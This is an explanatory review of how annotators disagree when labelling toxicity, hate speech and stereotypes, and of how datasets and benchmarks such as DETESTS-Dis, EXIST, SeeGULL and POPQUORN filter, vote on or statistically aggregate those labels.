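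These disagreements are about facts, such as whether the rappers in the drawing are dead, and someone who doesn't know who the rappers are has less information for judging the drawing. If the two students and one expert had voted on it, the students would have outvoted the better-informed expert. Race can't explain the experts' knowledge, since one of the students was Black too.

But the study does not show that the experts' labels were more accurate overall. Patton and colleagues had no independent record of what each tweet meant, and they treated the experts' understanding as the standard from the start. They interviewed the experts about tweets on which an expert had differed from the others, but didn't ask the students for their reasons. The experts had labeled the whole set in about 48 hours and admitted making some mistakes. If knowledge leads people to the same answer, the experts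 should have agreed with each other more than the students did. They did so on aggression, with a correlation of 0.54 compared with the students' 0.23. But the students agreed more on loss, at 0.82 compared with 0.66, and the two pairs agreed about equally on substance use.

Larger studies compare people inside and outside the group that a text targets. *ModelCitizens* (2025) calls it "missed harm" when outsiders overlook harm that insiders report, and "amplified harm" when outsiders see harm that insiders don't. Outsiders' toxicity ratings differed significantly from insiders' ratings. They were lower for content targeting Asian people but higher for content targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. It is therefore hard to attribute the disagreement simply to targets being more sensitive or outsiders being more callous.

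But anyone who uses the words "missed" and "amplified" is assuming that insiders are right. That assumption is sound if the question is whether a text would offend members of the group, as long as the insiders are a representative sample. It is much weaker if the question is whether a text is hateful, because the answer depends on what "hateful" means as well as on who feels hurt.

Comparisons with activists are ambiguous in the same way. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) cites a 2016 study in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowdworkers about hate speech. Activists may know more about how racists and sexists talk, but they also have firm political commitments, and either could explain the disagreement.

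### How much identity explains

If belonging to a group reliably brought either knowledge or prejudice, people's identities should explain much of their disagreement. To test this, Pei and Jurgens built POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 labels from nearly 1,500 people across four tasks, including rating the offensiveness of Reddit comments. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), they concluded that annotators' backgrounds influence their labels, and that on subjective tasks the differences are valid views, not mistakes. The first conclusion is a statistical finding, but the second is an interpretation, because a demographic difference in ratings would look the same if one group were wrong.

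Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings and found no overall effect of gender, age, ethnicity or any other annotator characteristic. Their model adjusted for some individuals being stricter than others. After filtering, 262 people had given about 13,000 ratings, or roughly 50 each. Without the adjustment, one strict woman's ratings would count as about 50 separate pieces of evidence that women are strict. Maurer and colleagues suggest that the adjustment may explain why their result differs from the original. They also found no overall effect of annotator characteristics in a second dataset, on hate speech.

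Their method discards small and uncertain effects, so it can't show that identity makes no difference. Some effects appeared only for combinations of traits. In the hate speech data, older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones if they were conservative and higher ratings if they were liberal, so an average over all older annotators would hide both patterns. By coincidence, more Hindu annotators had been assigned texts with slang and misspellings, which made it seem that they found such texts less hateful.

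In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that any single demographic attribute explained at most 1.7% of the variation between people's labels for the same text in DICES, the chatbot safety dataset. The maximum was 2.6% in POPQUORN and 6.2% in D3CODE, a large dataset of toxicity ratings from several countries. Two people from the same demographic group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two people from different groups.

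Those shares sound negligible, but they can go with noticeable gaps between groups. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men call a comment offensive, with equal numbers of each. Gender then explains only 1% of the variation, because most of it lies among women and among men. A 25-point gap would explain about 6%. Wang and colleagues write each label as the sum of three parts:

label = general view of the text + shift linked to demographics + individual remainder

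Individual variation within a group is large enough to hide the demographic shift in any one person's label. Averaging over *n* people from the group cuts the variance from these individual differences to 1/*n* of its original size, if the differences are independent, and leaves the demographic shift unchanged. Researchers can therefore find reliable differences between groups even though group membership is a weak predictor of any one member's label.

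Inferring a person's view from a group average is known as the ecological fallacy. Even if white annotators call AAE toxic more often on average, a particular one may never do so. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much group membership improves predictions once a model has learned from a person's own labels. They modelled 5,002 annotators individually and added components shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled the memberships so that, for example, the "women" component served a random set of people. Predictions were not significantly better with the real groups than with the shuffled ones.

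That result covers one attribute at a time. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, used the same toxicity data and found that full combinations of attributes did help predict individual labels. But they tested their models on new texts labeled largely by the same annotators as the training texts. A profile that lists someone's education, politics, age, gender, race, sexuality, income and religiosity may fit very few people, so the model may partly have learned individual annotators' labeling habits.

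Moral values may explain some of what demographics don't. When Maurer and colleagues split D3CODE's annotators into two random halves, the only characteristic with an independent effect in both was "care", which measures how much a person values protecting vulnerable people from harm. In another dataset, the strongest predictors were whether annotators were fine with seeing the comment and whether they wanted it removed. Those answers are close to toxicity ratings themselves, so they predict the label but don't explain it.

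Values and identity can both explain the same disagreement. A person's upbringing, religion or country may shape how much they value care, which then shapes their labels. In a statistical model that includes both identity and care, the whole effect will appear to come from care, even if identity influenced how much people value it.

### What would separate the two readings

If annotators' identity still correlates with their labels after controlling for individual strictness, recruiting different people would produce different labels, so a majority vote isn't neutral. The correlation doesn't show why the groups differ or which of them is right. If Black annotators rate a post as more offensive than white annotators do, they may have understood an allusion that the others missed, or both groups may have understood the post equally well but have different thresholds for calling it offensive.

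Annotators' reasons can help distinguish prejudice from knowledge, particularly if they contain something to check. If an annotator says that a gesture disrespects a gang, other people from the neighbourhood can confirm or deny it, but they can't do the same for "It just feels hostile." Researchers would have to ask both the majority and the dissenters for their reasons, since people who agree may have missed the same fact.

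A more direct test is to give everyone the missing information and ask them to label the text again. If the majority moves towards the dissenter after learning that the men in the drawing are dead, the dissenter had relevant knowledge. If both sides know the same facts and still disagree, differences in values or prejudice become more likely explanations. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which annotators changed their judgements of offensiveness when they learned the probable race or dialect of a text's author. The annotators may have understood the text better, or they may have been anxious not to seem racist, so an experimenter would also want to ask them what the text meant.

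To test for prejudice, researchers could instead show annotators the same insult aimed at different groups and see whether someone excuses it for one group and condemns it for another. Davani and colleagues came close with seven posts for each of eight groups, but the posts differed between groups. Asking annotators about their attitudes makes such a test more informative if the questions are about the group the text targets and don't repeat what the text says. The answers still depend on annotators' honesty and self-knowledge. As Davani and colleagues note, people's stated stereotypes can differ from their implicit ones, so an annotator who rates every group highly on a questionnaire may still be prejudiced when labelling.

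## How do the makers of stereotype datasets treat disagreement?

Some makers of stereotype datasets publish every annotator's vote, and others discard the items that annotators dispute. Either choice can be sensible, depending on what they asked the annotators. Someone can recognise a stereotype without believing it, or the reverse, so a "yes" means little unless we know the question.

### Three questions behind one label

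Annotators may have to say whether a text expresses a stereotype. One Spanish comment about immigration, "We will end up being a minority in our own country", never mentions immigrants, so the reader has to supply the belief behind it. Two annotators who know that belief equally well can still disagree about whether the comment expresses it.

Annotators can also judge whether a stereotype exists in their society. For *SeeGULL Multilingual*, Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues (2024) used a language model to generate pairs of a group and a trait in 20 languages, such as "French, love protests". Three people living in the country concerned then marked whether each pair was a stereotype. If one says "yes" and two say "no", all three may be right about what they have heard, because a belief can circulate in one region or generation and not in others.

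Annotators may also have to judge whether a stereotype is offensive or true. Bhutani and colleagues collected offensiveness ratings separately from judgements of whether annotators recognised a stereotype, and the two can differ. Only two of three Italian annotators recognised a stereotype linking people from Lucania with the mafia, but all three offensiveness ratings were the maximum. Disagreement about offence reflects values and feelings more than knowledge.

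Whether a stereotype is true is harder to separate from the other questions. Bhutani and colleagues' annotators could answer "unsure" if they lacked confidence or if they thought a pair was factual. An annotator who had never heard that a group is lazy could therefore give the same answer as one who was convinced of it.

### A corpus that keeps every vote

The comment about becoming a minority comes from DETESTS-Dis, a Spanish dataset that Schmeisser-Nieto, Pastells and colleagues (2024) describe in *Overview of DETESTS-Dis at IberLEF 2024*. The dataset contains 6,762 sentences from comments on news articles about immigration and 5,349 tweets responding to racist hoaxes. A linguistics researcher and two trained students marked whether each text contained a stereotype. If it did, they also marked whether the stereotype was implicit, meaning the reader has to infer it. They could see the surrounding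 conversation, and they met weekly with a senior researcher to discuss difficult cases.

The three annotators agreed on 84% of the texts, but in most of those nobody saw a stereotype. At least one annotator saw a stereotype in 4,899 texts, and all three did in only 61% of these. In 1,373 of the rest, only one annotator saw a stereotype, so a majority vote labels them "no stereotype".

Among the news comments, a lone "yes" was about five times as common as a lone "no" (877 versus 178). One annotator may have had a looser standard, or different annotators may have noticed different implications. The organisers released the individual labels alongside the majority label, so researchers can investigate.

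Schmeisser-Nieto and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75 for stereotypes in the tweets and 0.57 in the comments. The published vote counts give the same figure for the tweets but about 0.76 for the comments, so the 0.57 may come from an earlier round of labelling.

Agreement on implicitness was much lower, at 0.41 for the comments and 0.15 for the tweets. In the final labels, 81% of the stereotypes in the comments are implicit, compared with only 21% of those in the tweets. News comments may be more indirect than replies to hoaxes, but with agreement this low, some of the gap could come from how annotators separated implicit from explicit. Even the organisers' example of an explicit stereotype, a remark that an unpopular party wants "the vote of illegal immigrants", leaves the reader to work out what it implies about immigrants.

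Keeping three votes gives only a rough measure of the spread of opinion, because the share of "yes" votes can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If 60% of Spanish readers would see a stereotype in a comment, three readers picked at random would produce those four values 6%, 29%, 43% and 22% of the time, so the majority would say "no" in about a third of cases. The DETESTS-Dis annotators were three linguists, not randomly picked readers, and they discussed their doubts together. Their votes therefore show where trained readers still differ, not how the Spanish public would divide.

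In EXIST, a series of competitions on sexism, six annotators label each tweet, so the share who call it sexist can take seven possible values. Two students, a man and a woman, labelled each of the TikTok videos added in 2025, so for those videos the share can take only three.

### Do soft labels improve performance?

Rosso and colleagues conclude from DETESTS-Dis and EXIST that training on soft labels instead of hard ones brings a "clear performance improvement". The published results don't establish this.

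The DETESTS-Dis organisers scored hard and soft predictions separately. They compared both with BETO, a Spanish language model they had trained on the task.

| Task and scoring | Best entry | BETO | Entries that beat BETO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype, hard labels (F1, higher is better) | 0.724 | 0.663 | 5 of 15 |
| Stereotype, soft labels (cross-entropy, lower is better) | 0.841 | 0.893 | 3 of 7 |
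| Implicitness, hard labels (normalised ICM, higher is better) | 0.524 | 0.546 | 0 of 8 |
| Implicitness, soft labels (normalised ICM-Soft, higher is better) | 0.403 | 0.379 | 3 of 5 |

F1 combines the share of stereotypes that a system detects with the share of the texts it flags that are stereotypes. Cross-entropy is a penalty that grows as a system's probabilities move away from the annotators' soft labels. ICM is higher when a system's categories share more information with the correct ones, and ICM-Soft extends this to probabilities. An F1 of 0.724 and a cross-entropy of 0.841 are on different scales, so comparing them doesn't show which kind of training worked better.

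The soft-label results were also poor in absolute terms. The best entry scored 0.841, while a perfect system would have scored 0.255, not zero, because the labels themselves contain disagreement. A system that answered 0.5 for every text would score 1 if the organisers used base-2 logarithms and 0.69 if they used natural ones, so the best entry was either modestly better than that system or worse.

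A fair test would train the same model once on each kind of label and score both versions in the same way. The competition provides only weak evidence. The two teams that did best at detecting stereotypes with hard labels trained a separate model for each annotator and took a majority vote of the predictions. This suggests that individual labels are useful, but neither team trained on soft labels, and the teams differed in other ways. On implicitness, the best team predicted soft labels and converted them into hard ones, but it scored lower than BETO, a model the organisers trained directly on hard labels.

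The EXIST results have the same problem. The organisers used the same tweets each year from 2023 to 2025, and the best F1 for detecting sexism hardly changed, at 0.811, 0.794 and 0.817. The best normalised score on soft labels was 0.676 in 2024 and 0.670 in 2025. *Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025) reports a best normalised score of 0.841 on hard labels that year, but this doesn't show that hard labels work better. Each score is normalised against a perfect answer for its own type of label. The hard evaluation also leaves out tweets on which annotators were tied, and these are likely to be among the most difficult.

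In that edition, 153 of 158 hard-label entries and 63 of 65 soft-label entries beat the strongest baseline. That baseline labeled every tweet "not sexist", so the contrast with the DETESTS-Dis results is less impressive than it sounds.

Even two measures of soft-label performance can rank different systems first. The 2025 winner on ICM-Soft had a higher (worse) cross-entropy than twelve other entries. Two of those twelve scored 0.495 and 0.517, which is better than the 0.547 that the annotators' own soft labels would score. That is impossible if a system's probabilities for "sexist" and "not sexist" add up to 1, so those two entries' probabilities probably didn't. The two entries ranked 56th and 52nd on ICM-Soft.

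For 2026, the organisers have added recordings of people's brain activity, heart rate and eye movements as they look at the material, according to UNED's *Why EXIST?*. These signals might show that someone who answered "not sexist" still reacted strongly, but they wouldn't show whether the answer was wrong.

### Why benchmark builders filter

DETESTS-Dis and EXIST provide texts for training classifiers. Many other stereotype datasets are benchmarks, fixed tests that measure whether a language model favours stereotypes. Benchmark builders have a stronger reason to remove disputed items, because a bad item can make a model's answer meaningless.

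Two influential early benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs (2020) and StereoSet (2021), test whether a model finds a stereotypical sentence more likely than an alternative. *WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026) summarises a 2021 critique of both by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues. In StereoSet, the alternative often failed to counter the stereotype. For example, it merely negated the stereotype, stated a fact or said something irrelevant about the group. Some pairs compared groups that weren't comparable. If a model prefers the sentence labelled stereotypical in such a pair, it may just prefer the more natural sentence.

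Four benchmarks from 2026 deal with this in different ways:

- Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, collected Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German. Annotators chose between "no stereotype" and six labels, positive or negative for each of gender, race and religion.
- Gomes, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaBBQ*, wrote question templates about stereotypes in Bangladesh. Annotators said which of two groups a question pointed to, answering as most Bangladeshis would, and rated how common the attitude was from 1 to 3.
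- Hanif, Azmi and colleagues (2026), in *IndoBias*, wrote pairs of Indonesian sentences that differ only in the trait they give a group, such as "friendly" or "stiff". Annotators judged whether each pair reflected a recognisable local stereotype.
- Makovska and colleagues covered Ukrainian veterans and people displaced within Ukraine. Each item has a stereotype, a counter-stereotype and an unrelated sentence, and annotators accepted or flagged each sentence.

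| Benchmark | Who judged | Rule | Agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | Three native speakers per post, from Mechanical Turk | All three must choose the same stereotype label | 66% of posts passed | 17,258 of 26,020 passed, 12,000 used |
| Gomes and colleagues | Three Bangladeshi students | Two of three must pick the intended group, and average commonness must be at least 1.5 | AC1 0.56–0.80, Fleiss' kappa 0.02–0.45 | 372 of 466 kept |
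| Hanif and colleagues | Five native Indonesian speakers | Three of five must recognise the stereotype | Cohen's kappa above 0.8 | 544 pairs kept |
| Makovska and colleagues | At least two reviewers per item, from a pool of 50 | The authors revise flagged items | AC1 0.80, Krippendorff's alpha 0.03 | 284 of 1,006 revised |

Unlike kappa and alpha, AC1 stays high when nearly everyone gives the same answer. In *WarBias*, about 90% of first-round verdicts were "accept", and two reviewers of the same item agreed 83% of the time, yet alpha was 0.03. The agreement figures in the table therefore can't be used to rank the four groups of annotators by quality.

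Sun's rule removed very different shares of the posts in each language. Only 47% of the Spanish posts and 54% of the English ones passed, compared with 85% of the French and 87% of the German. Not every rejection is necessarily a disagreement, since all three annotators may have agreed that some of the rejected posts contained no stereotype. Even so, the uneven filtering makes Sun's comparison of models' scores across the four languages less reliable.

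Hanif and colleagues' main text gives the number of pairs kept but not the number drafted. Annotators must have rejected some drafts, because they can reach a kappa above 0.8 only if they also agree about what to reject.

Which templates are kept depends on the annotators as well as the rule. Gomes and colleagues used the answers of students who read the templates in English. Other annotators read the Bangla versions, and applying the same rule to their answers would have kept 396 templates instead of 372. The researchers decided to use only the English answers after the first model runs, so they could have chosen a rule that suited their results, although the annotators never saw any model's answers.

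Makovska and colleagues took nearly all their 120 claims from research and monitoring reports and had two outside sociologists review the list, rather than putting each stereotype's existence to a vote. Reviewers then checked how well the sentences expressed those claims. All 284 revised items needed a new counter-stereotype, but only 27 also needed a new stereotype sentence. Blodgett and colleagues had found the same weakness in StereoSet. Rewriting fixed these 284 items without discarding the stereotypes. The drawback is that Makovska and colleagues made the final decision whenever reviewers objected, and they had not specifically recruited any veterans or displaced people as reviewers.

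### What a unanimity rule removes

Agreement filters are more likely to remove stereotypes that fewer people recognise. If a share *p* of the population recognises a stereotype, the chance that three independently chosen annotators all recognise it is *p*³. Under a filter that requires all three to recognise it, a stereotype known to 90% of people has a 73% chance of being kept, while one known to 60% has only a 22% chance.

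| Share of people who recognise the stereotype | At least one of three | At least two of three | At least three of five | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 97% | 99% | 73% |
| 60% | 94% | 65% | 68% | 22% |
| 30% | 66% | 22% | 16% | 3% |

Real annotators aren't independent. Three students from similar backgrounds tend to know the same stereotypes, so more moderately known stereotypes survive than the table shows, but only those that students know. A stereotype known mainly to older people, or to the group it targets, is less likely to survive.

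The same arithmetic explains why builders like strict rules. If only 20% of people would mistakenly accept a badly written item, it has a 49% chance of getting at least one vote out of three, a 10% chance of getting at least two, and a less than 1% chance of getting all three. Requiring a unanimous vote keeps out almost all such items, but it also rejects many good ones.

Keeping only the stereotypes that every annotator recognises can change a model's bias score even if the model stays the same. Suppose a dataset starts with 100 stereotypes that 90% of people recognise and 100 that 60% recognise. A model picks the stereotypical answer for 80% of the first group and 60% of the second, or 70% overall. After filtering, about 73 stereotypes from the first group and 22 from the second remain, and the model's score rises to 75%. If the model were more biased on the less familiar stereotypes, filtering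 would lower its score instead.

Gomes and colleagues' results suggest that models are more biased on the templates that pass the filter. They tested four models on the 372 templates they kept and the 94 they rejected, and all four were more biased on the kept ones, in both languages. The bias score is based on questions where the text doesn't reveal the answer, so the model should say that it doesn't know. The score is zero if the model's other answers favour neither side, and rises towards 1 as more of them fit the stereotype. On the English templates, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.475 on those that passed and 0.179 on those that failed. It would have scored roughly 0.42 over all 466, so the filter raised its score by about 0.06.

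There are two explanations, and both could be true. Models may have learned widely known stereotypes more thoroughly because those appear more often in their training text. Or the failed templates may have been unclear about which group they meant, leaving little bias to measure. The second explanation fits slightly better, since nearly all of the templates failed because too few annotators picked the intended group, and only two failed for describing an uncommon attitude. The failed templates also differed in topic, with 38 of the 94 coming from the category on age and politics.

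Filtering may affect Sun's score differently. The score measures how consistently a model picks one side when asked ten times, so a model that always rejects a stereotype scores as high as one that always chooses it.

Hanif and colleagues acknowledge that a filter based on agreement excludes groups without widely known stereotypes. Indonesia has more than 1,300 ethnic groups, and many people will have no shared image of the smaller ones. The researchers therefore built a second test that needs no agreed stereotype, in which models assign one of two opposite traits, such as "lawless" or "law-abiding", to people from 336 groups and institutions. One model, Qwen3-8B, gave the Korowai, a marginalised people in Papua, worse ratings for basic needs and wellbeing than the much larger Javanese and Sundanese groups. The test can show that a model treats groups differently, but not whether it is repeating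 a belief that people in Indonesia hold.

### The same stereotypes in two countries

Bhutani and colleagues took the opposite approach to Sun and kept any pair that at least one of three annotators marked as a stereotype. They published the number of votes and left the filtering to users. The dataset contains 25,861 stereotypes. For three languages, annotators in two countries judged many of the same pairs, so users can directly see the effect of a stricter rule.

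| Country (language, number of shared pairs) | At least one vote | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain (Spanish, 1,229) | 65.8% | 31.0% | 11.6% |
| Mexico (Spanish, 1,229) | 89.6% | 35.2% | 9.6% |
| Portugal (Portuguese, 1,138) | 79.7% | 45.4% | 21.9% |
| Brazil (Portuguese, 1,138) | 98.0% | 74.5% | 27.7% |
| India (Bengali, 650) | 67.5% | 35.6% | 10.3% |
| Bangladesh (Bengali, 650) | 97.5% | 87.5% | 44.3% |

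Mexico has far more of these stereotypes than Spain if one annotator's vote is enough to count a stereotype, but Spain has slightly more if the vote must be unanimous. Brazil's lead over Portugal falls from 29 percentage points under a majority rule to 6 under unanimity.

Bhutani and colleagues attribute the differences to culture, and some pairs support this explanation. All three annotators in Mexico recognised a stereotype of Guatemalans as indigenous, and none in Spain did, which makes sense given that Guatemala borders Mexico. But the totals could also reflect how readily a few annotators say "yes". In Mexico, nine pairs in ten got at least one vote, but only about a third got a second, which is what one very lenient annotator among three would produce.

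With the vote counts, a user can test a model at all three thresholds and check whether the conclusion holds. Users of a benchmark with only unanimous items can't do this, because they have no disputed items to compare.

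## What is lost when labels are decided by vote?

Most toxicity datasets use majority vote, a looser rule than unanimity. A text gets whichever label more than half of its annotators chose. The rule is easy to apply because it requires no answer key and no information about the annotators. It is also easy to audit because anyone with the individual answers can recount them.

Voting also reduces random error. If a text has one correct label and each of five annotators independently has an 80% chance of choosing it, the majority is right 94% of the time. At the 3% error rate implied by Röttger and colleagues' detailed rules, a vote of three would be wrong on about 0.3% of posts.

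Majority voting makes labels more accurate only if annotators are more likely than not to be right about the particular text, not just about most texts. If one annotator in five recognises a coded insult, a majority of five annotators will label it toxic about 6% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 1% of the time, so extra annotators make the wrong label more likely. Voting also doesn't correct mistakes that annotators share.

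### How often the majority overrules people

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) compared majority labels with individual annotators' views on five tasks. To filter out careless mistakes, they estimated each annotator's primary label, the one that person would give most often if asked repeatedly. Majority labels matched 99.7% of primary labels when annotators picked the meaning of a word such as "java", 91.1% when they named the object in a photo, and only 62.6% when they judged the credibility of news articles.

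The toxicity data consisted of comments that Jigsaw had collected. When the majority label was "toxic", about 77% of the individual primary labels were "toxic". But only 49% of all the individual "toxic" labels belonged to comments that the majority called toxic, so the majority overruled about half of the judgements that a comment was toxic.

To estimate how many of those judgements were slips, the researchers used 100,696 cases in which someone had labelled the same comment again. If each answer has a chance *f* of differing from the person's primary label, two answers from that person will differ with probability 2*f*(1 − *f*). In one band of contested comments, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives an *f* of about 18%. Correcting for slips lowered the share of "toxic" judgements that the majority overruled from 59% to 51%.

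The true figure may be even lower. Gordon and colleagues tested their method on comments that the same person had labelled at least three times, and it removed only about 27% of the error that slips had caused in measured accuracy.

### A different panel, a different label

Suppose 60% of the population finds a text toxic. The chance that at least three of five randomly chosen annotators call it toxic is:

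10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

Two independent panels of five will then give the text different labels 2 × 0.68 × 0.32, or about 43%, of the time.

| Share of population that finds the text toxic | Vote of five gives "toxic" | Two panels of 5 disagree | Two panels of 25 disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 94% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 84% | 27% | 3% |
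| 60% | 68% | 43% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Larger panels make the label more stable, but a stable "toxic" still hides the 40% who disagree.

Mitchell Gordon told VentureBeat that when he and his Stanford colleague Michael Bernstein simulated collecting a popular toxicity dataset again with different annotators, "something like 40%" of the labels flipped. That is close to the 43% in the table, but for 40% of labels to flip across a whole dataset, annotators would have to be split almost evenly on nearly every comment.

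Another toxicity dataset suggests a figure lower than 40%. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used 107,620 comments, each rated by five annotators, and counted any rating above "non-toxic" as toxic. Annotators disagreed 35.9% of the time. If that is the rate for random pairs of annotators, the majority votes of two random panels of five would differ on at least 16% of comments (if all comments were equally contentious) and at most 36% (if annotators were either unanimous or evenly split on each comment). Gordon did not name the dataset used in the simulation that produced the 40% figure, so that figure may describe more divisive comments, or only those that the first panel had called toxic.

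Contested comments are common. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), annotators disagreed in some way about 85% of comments, though that figure includes disagreement about whether they were comfortable seeing a comment as well as whether it was toxic.

### Whose answers disappear

Instability matters more because some annotators are outvoted more often than others. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* tested this by calculating Cohen's kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority's, for eight tasks in three datasets. Kappa was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 annotators who judged whether texts expressed disgust. It was similarly low for more than 450 of the 1,481 who judged whether texts were positive or negative.

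Some of those people may have been careless. But the comparison overstates how often annotators agreed with the majority, because each person's own answer counted towards it. The positive-or-negative dataset has about four answers per text, so each annotator supplied roughly a quarter of the vote that the researchers compared them with.

Of the three datasets, only that one included information about annotators' backgrounds. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority and Black annotators had 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Political moderates agreed with the majority slightly more than conservatives or liberals did, but differences by politics and gender were not significant.

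This is weak evidence that voting gives less weight to Black annotators' views on toxicity. The annotators labeled sentiment, not toxicity, and the gap between groups is only about a fifth of the typical spread within each group. The reported test also implies about 2,390 observations, more than the number of annotators, so some people may have been counted more than once, which would make the result look more certain than it was.

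The make-up of the annotator pool is a more direct concern. In the toxicity data that Gordon and colleagues used for *Jury Learning*, White people made up 74% of the average panel. When White and Black annotators disagree about a comment, a majority vote will usually produce the White annotators' label.

### Weighing annotators instead of counting them

Several statistical models try to improve on a simple count. They make different assumptions about truth, and so they treat sincere dissenters differently.

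| Method | What it estimates about annotators | What it takes the truth to be | What happens to a sincere dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Nothing | One label per text | Loses the vote |
| Dawid–Skene | How often they give each wrong label | One label per text | Loses weight after repeated dissent |
| Rasch | How readily they call something hateful | One position per text on a single scale | Counts as strict or lenient |
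| NUTMEG | How often they ignore the task | One label per text for each subpopulation | Keeps a say if their own group agrees |

The oldest of these models dates from 1979. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene wanted to recover patients' true answers from the recorded ones. Their model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person chooses each label for texts of each true class. For example, an annotator might label 90% of toxic texts and 30% of harmless texts as toxic.

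If we know everyone's confusion matrix, we can calculate the probability that a text is toxic:

P(toxic | answers) = π × A / (π × A + (1 − π) × B)

Here π is the share of all texts that are toxic. A is the product of each annotator's chance of giving the answer they gave if the text is toxic, and B is the corresponding product if the text is harmless.

Suppose half of all texts are toxic and annotators make errors independently. An annotator who is right 95% of the time calls a text toxic, and two who are each right 60% of the time call it harmless. The probability of getting these three labels is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 if the text is toxic and 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 if it is harmless. The probability that the text is toxic is therefore 0.152 / (0.152 + 0.018), or about 89%. A majority vote would label it harmless because it ignores how accurate each annotator is.

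In practice nobody knows the confusion matrices, so researchers estimate them along with the labels. The procedure, called expectation-maximisation, has four steps, which *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of videos labelled for boredom and engagement, lays out as follows:

1. Estimate the most likely correct label for each item from the annotators' answers.
2. Treat those labels as correct and calculate each annotator's error rates.
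3. Use the error rates to recalculate the most likely label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates meet a set threshold or the procedure has run a set number of times.

Without an answer key, the model can estimate annotators' reliability only from how often they agree with each other. An expert who repeatedly recognises gang signs that the other annotators miss will look unreliable, so the model will give their answers less weight. The weights are based on estimated accuracy and don't account for how much a person has at stake in the decision.

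The data can't rule out that every label is reversed and every annotator is usually wrong, because this would explain the answers equally well. Researchers have to exclude that possibility from the start. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, began by assuming that every annotator was right 70% of the time. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) instead began with 400 items that people had already labelled, which provides an outside standard but doesn't settle who should set it.

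Dawid and Skene also assumed that annotators' errors are independent and that each annotator behaves the same way on every text with the same true label, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. Neither assumption is likely to hold for toxicity. Annotators with similar backgrounds tend to miss the same allusions, and someone can be good at spotting racism but poor at spotting insults to disabled people. If five people share a blind spot, the model counts their answers as five separate pieces of evidence and becomes too certain. Singer and colleagues note that the method sometimes produces probabilities bunched so close to 0 and 1 that they had to spread them out before using them.

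### Treating strictness as a trait

Two annotators can rank comments in the same order but set different thresholds for hate speech. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) describes a model that separates the ranking from the threshold. It places comments on a continuous scale from supportive speech to calls for genocide. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which uses this approach, contains about 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, rated by roughly 10,000 crowdworkers.

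Annotators answer ten questions about each comment. For a yes-or-no question, the model can be written as:

log(P(yes) / P(no)) = comment's score − annotator's severity − question's difficulty

Questions with more than two ordered answers add a threshold for each step up. *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that annotators with higher severity are *less* likely to see hate speech in a comment. The term comes from exam marking, where a severe marker gives low scores, so most people would call a "severe" annotator lenient.

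If a comment has a score of 1 and a question has a difficulty of 0, an annotator with a severity of 0 has a 73% chance of answering "yes", and one with a severity of 2 has a 27% chance. They will often disagree, but the model doesn't count either as wrong. The model also helps with unstable panels. If a comment happens to get five lenient annotators, the model raises its score to compensate.

The drawback is that the model works only if all annotators would rank comments in the same order, from least to most hateful. Sap and colleagues found that conservative annotators were more lenient than liberal ones about anti-Black posts but stricter about swearing, so no single severity score can describe both differences. And if members of a targeted group have good reason to be stricter, the model still adjusts for their strictness as it would for anyone else's.

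### One answer for each group

The model in *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) gives each text a separate true label for each subpopulation, such as women and men, instead of one true label for everybody. It assumes that on each text an annotator either gives their group's true label or "spams", meaning they answer without regard to that label. The model estimates every group's labels and every annotator's rate of spamming together.

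The first test of NUTMEG used simulated data, with 150 annotators split 80–20 between a majority and a minority, and five answers for each of 500 texts. Older models recovered the majority's labels well, but their accuracy for the minority fell as the two groups disagreed more. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' labels. Its estimates of each annotator's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with their true reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that allows only one true label per text.

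The labels of small groups are still hard to recover. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, NUTMEG recovered 92% of the minority's labels from five answers per text. With a 10% minority, it would have needed more than 15 answers per text to do as well. Five randomly chosen annotators include nobody from such a group 59% of the time, and the model then has to infer the group's answer from other texts.

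The simulated annotators also fit NUTMEG's assumption that everyone in a group shares one view. Wang, Zhang and colleagues' results showed that real groups are much less uniform. If a woman sincerely disagrees with most other women, NUTMEG treats her answer as spam, just as a majority vote would discard the answer of someone who disagrees with most annotators.

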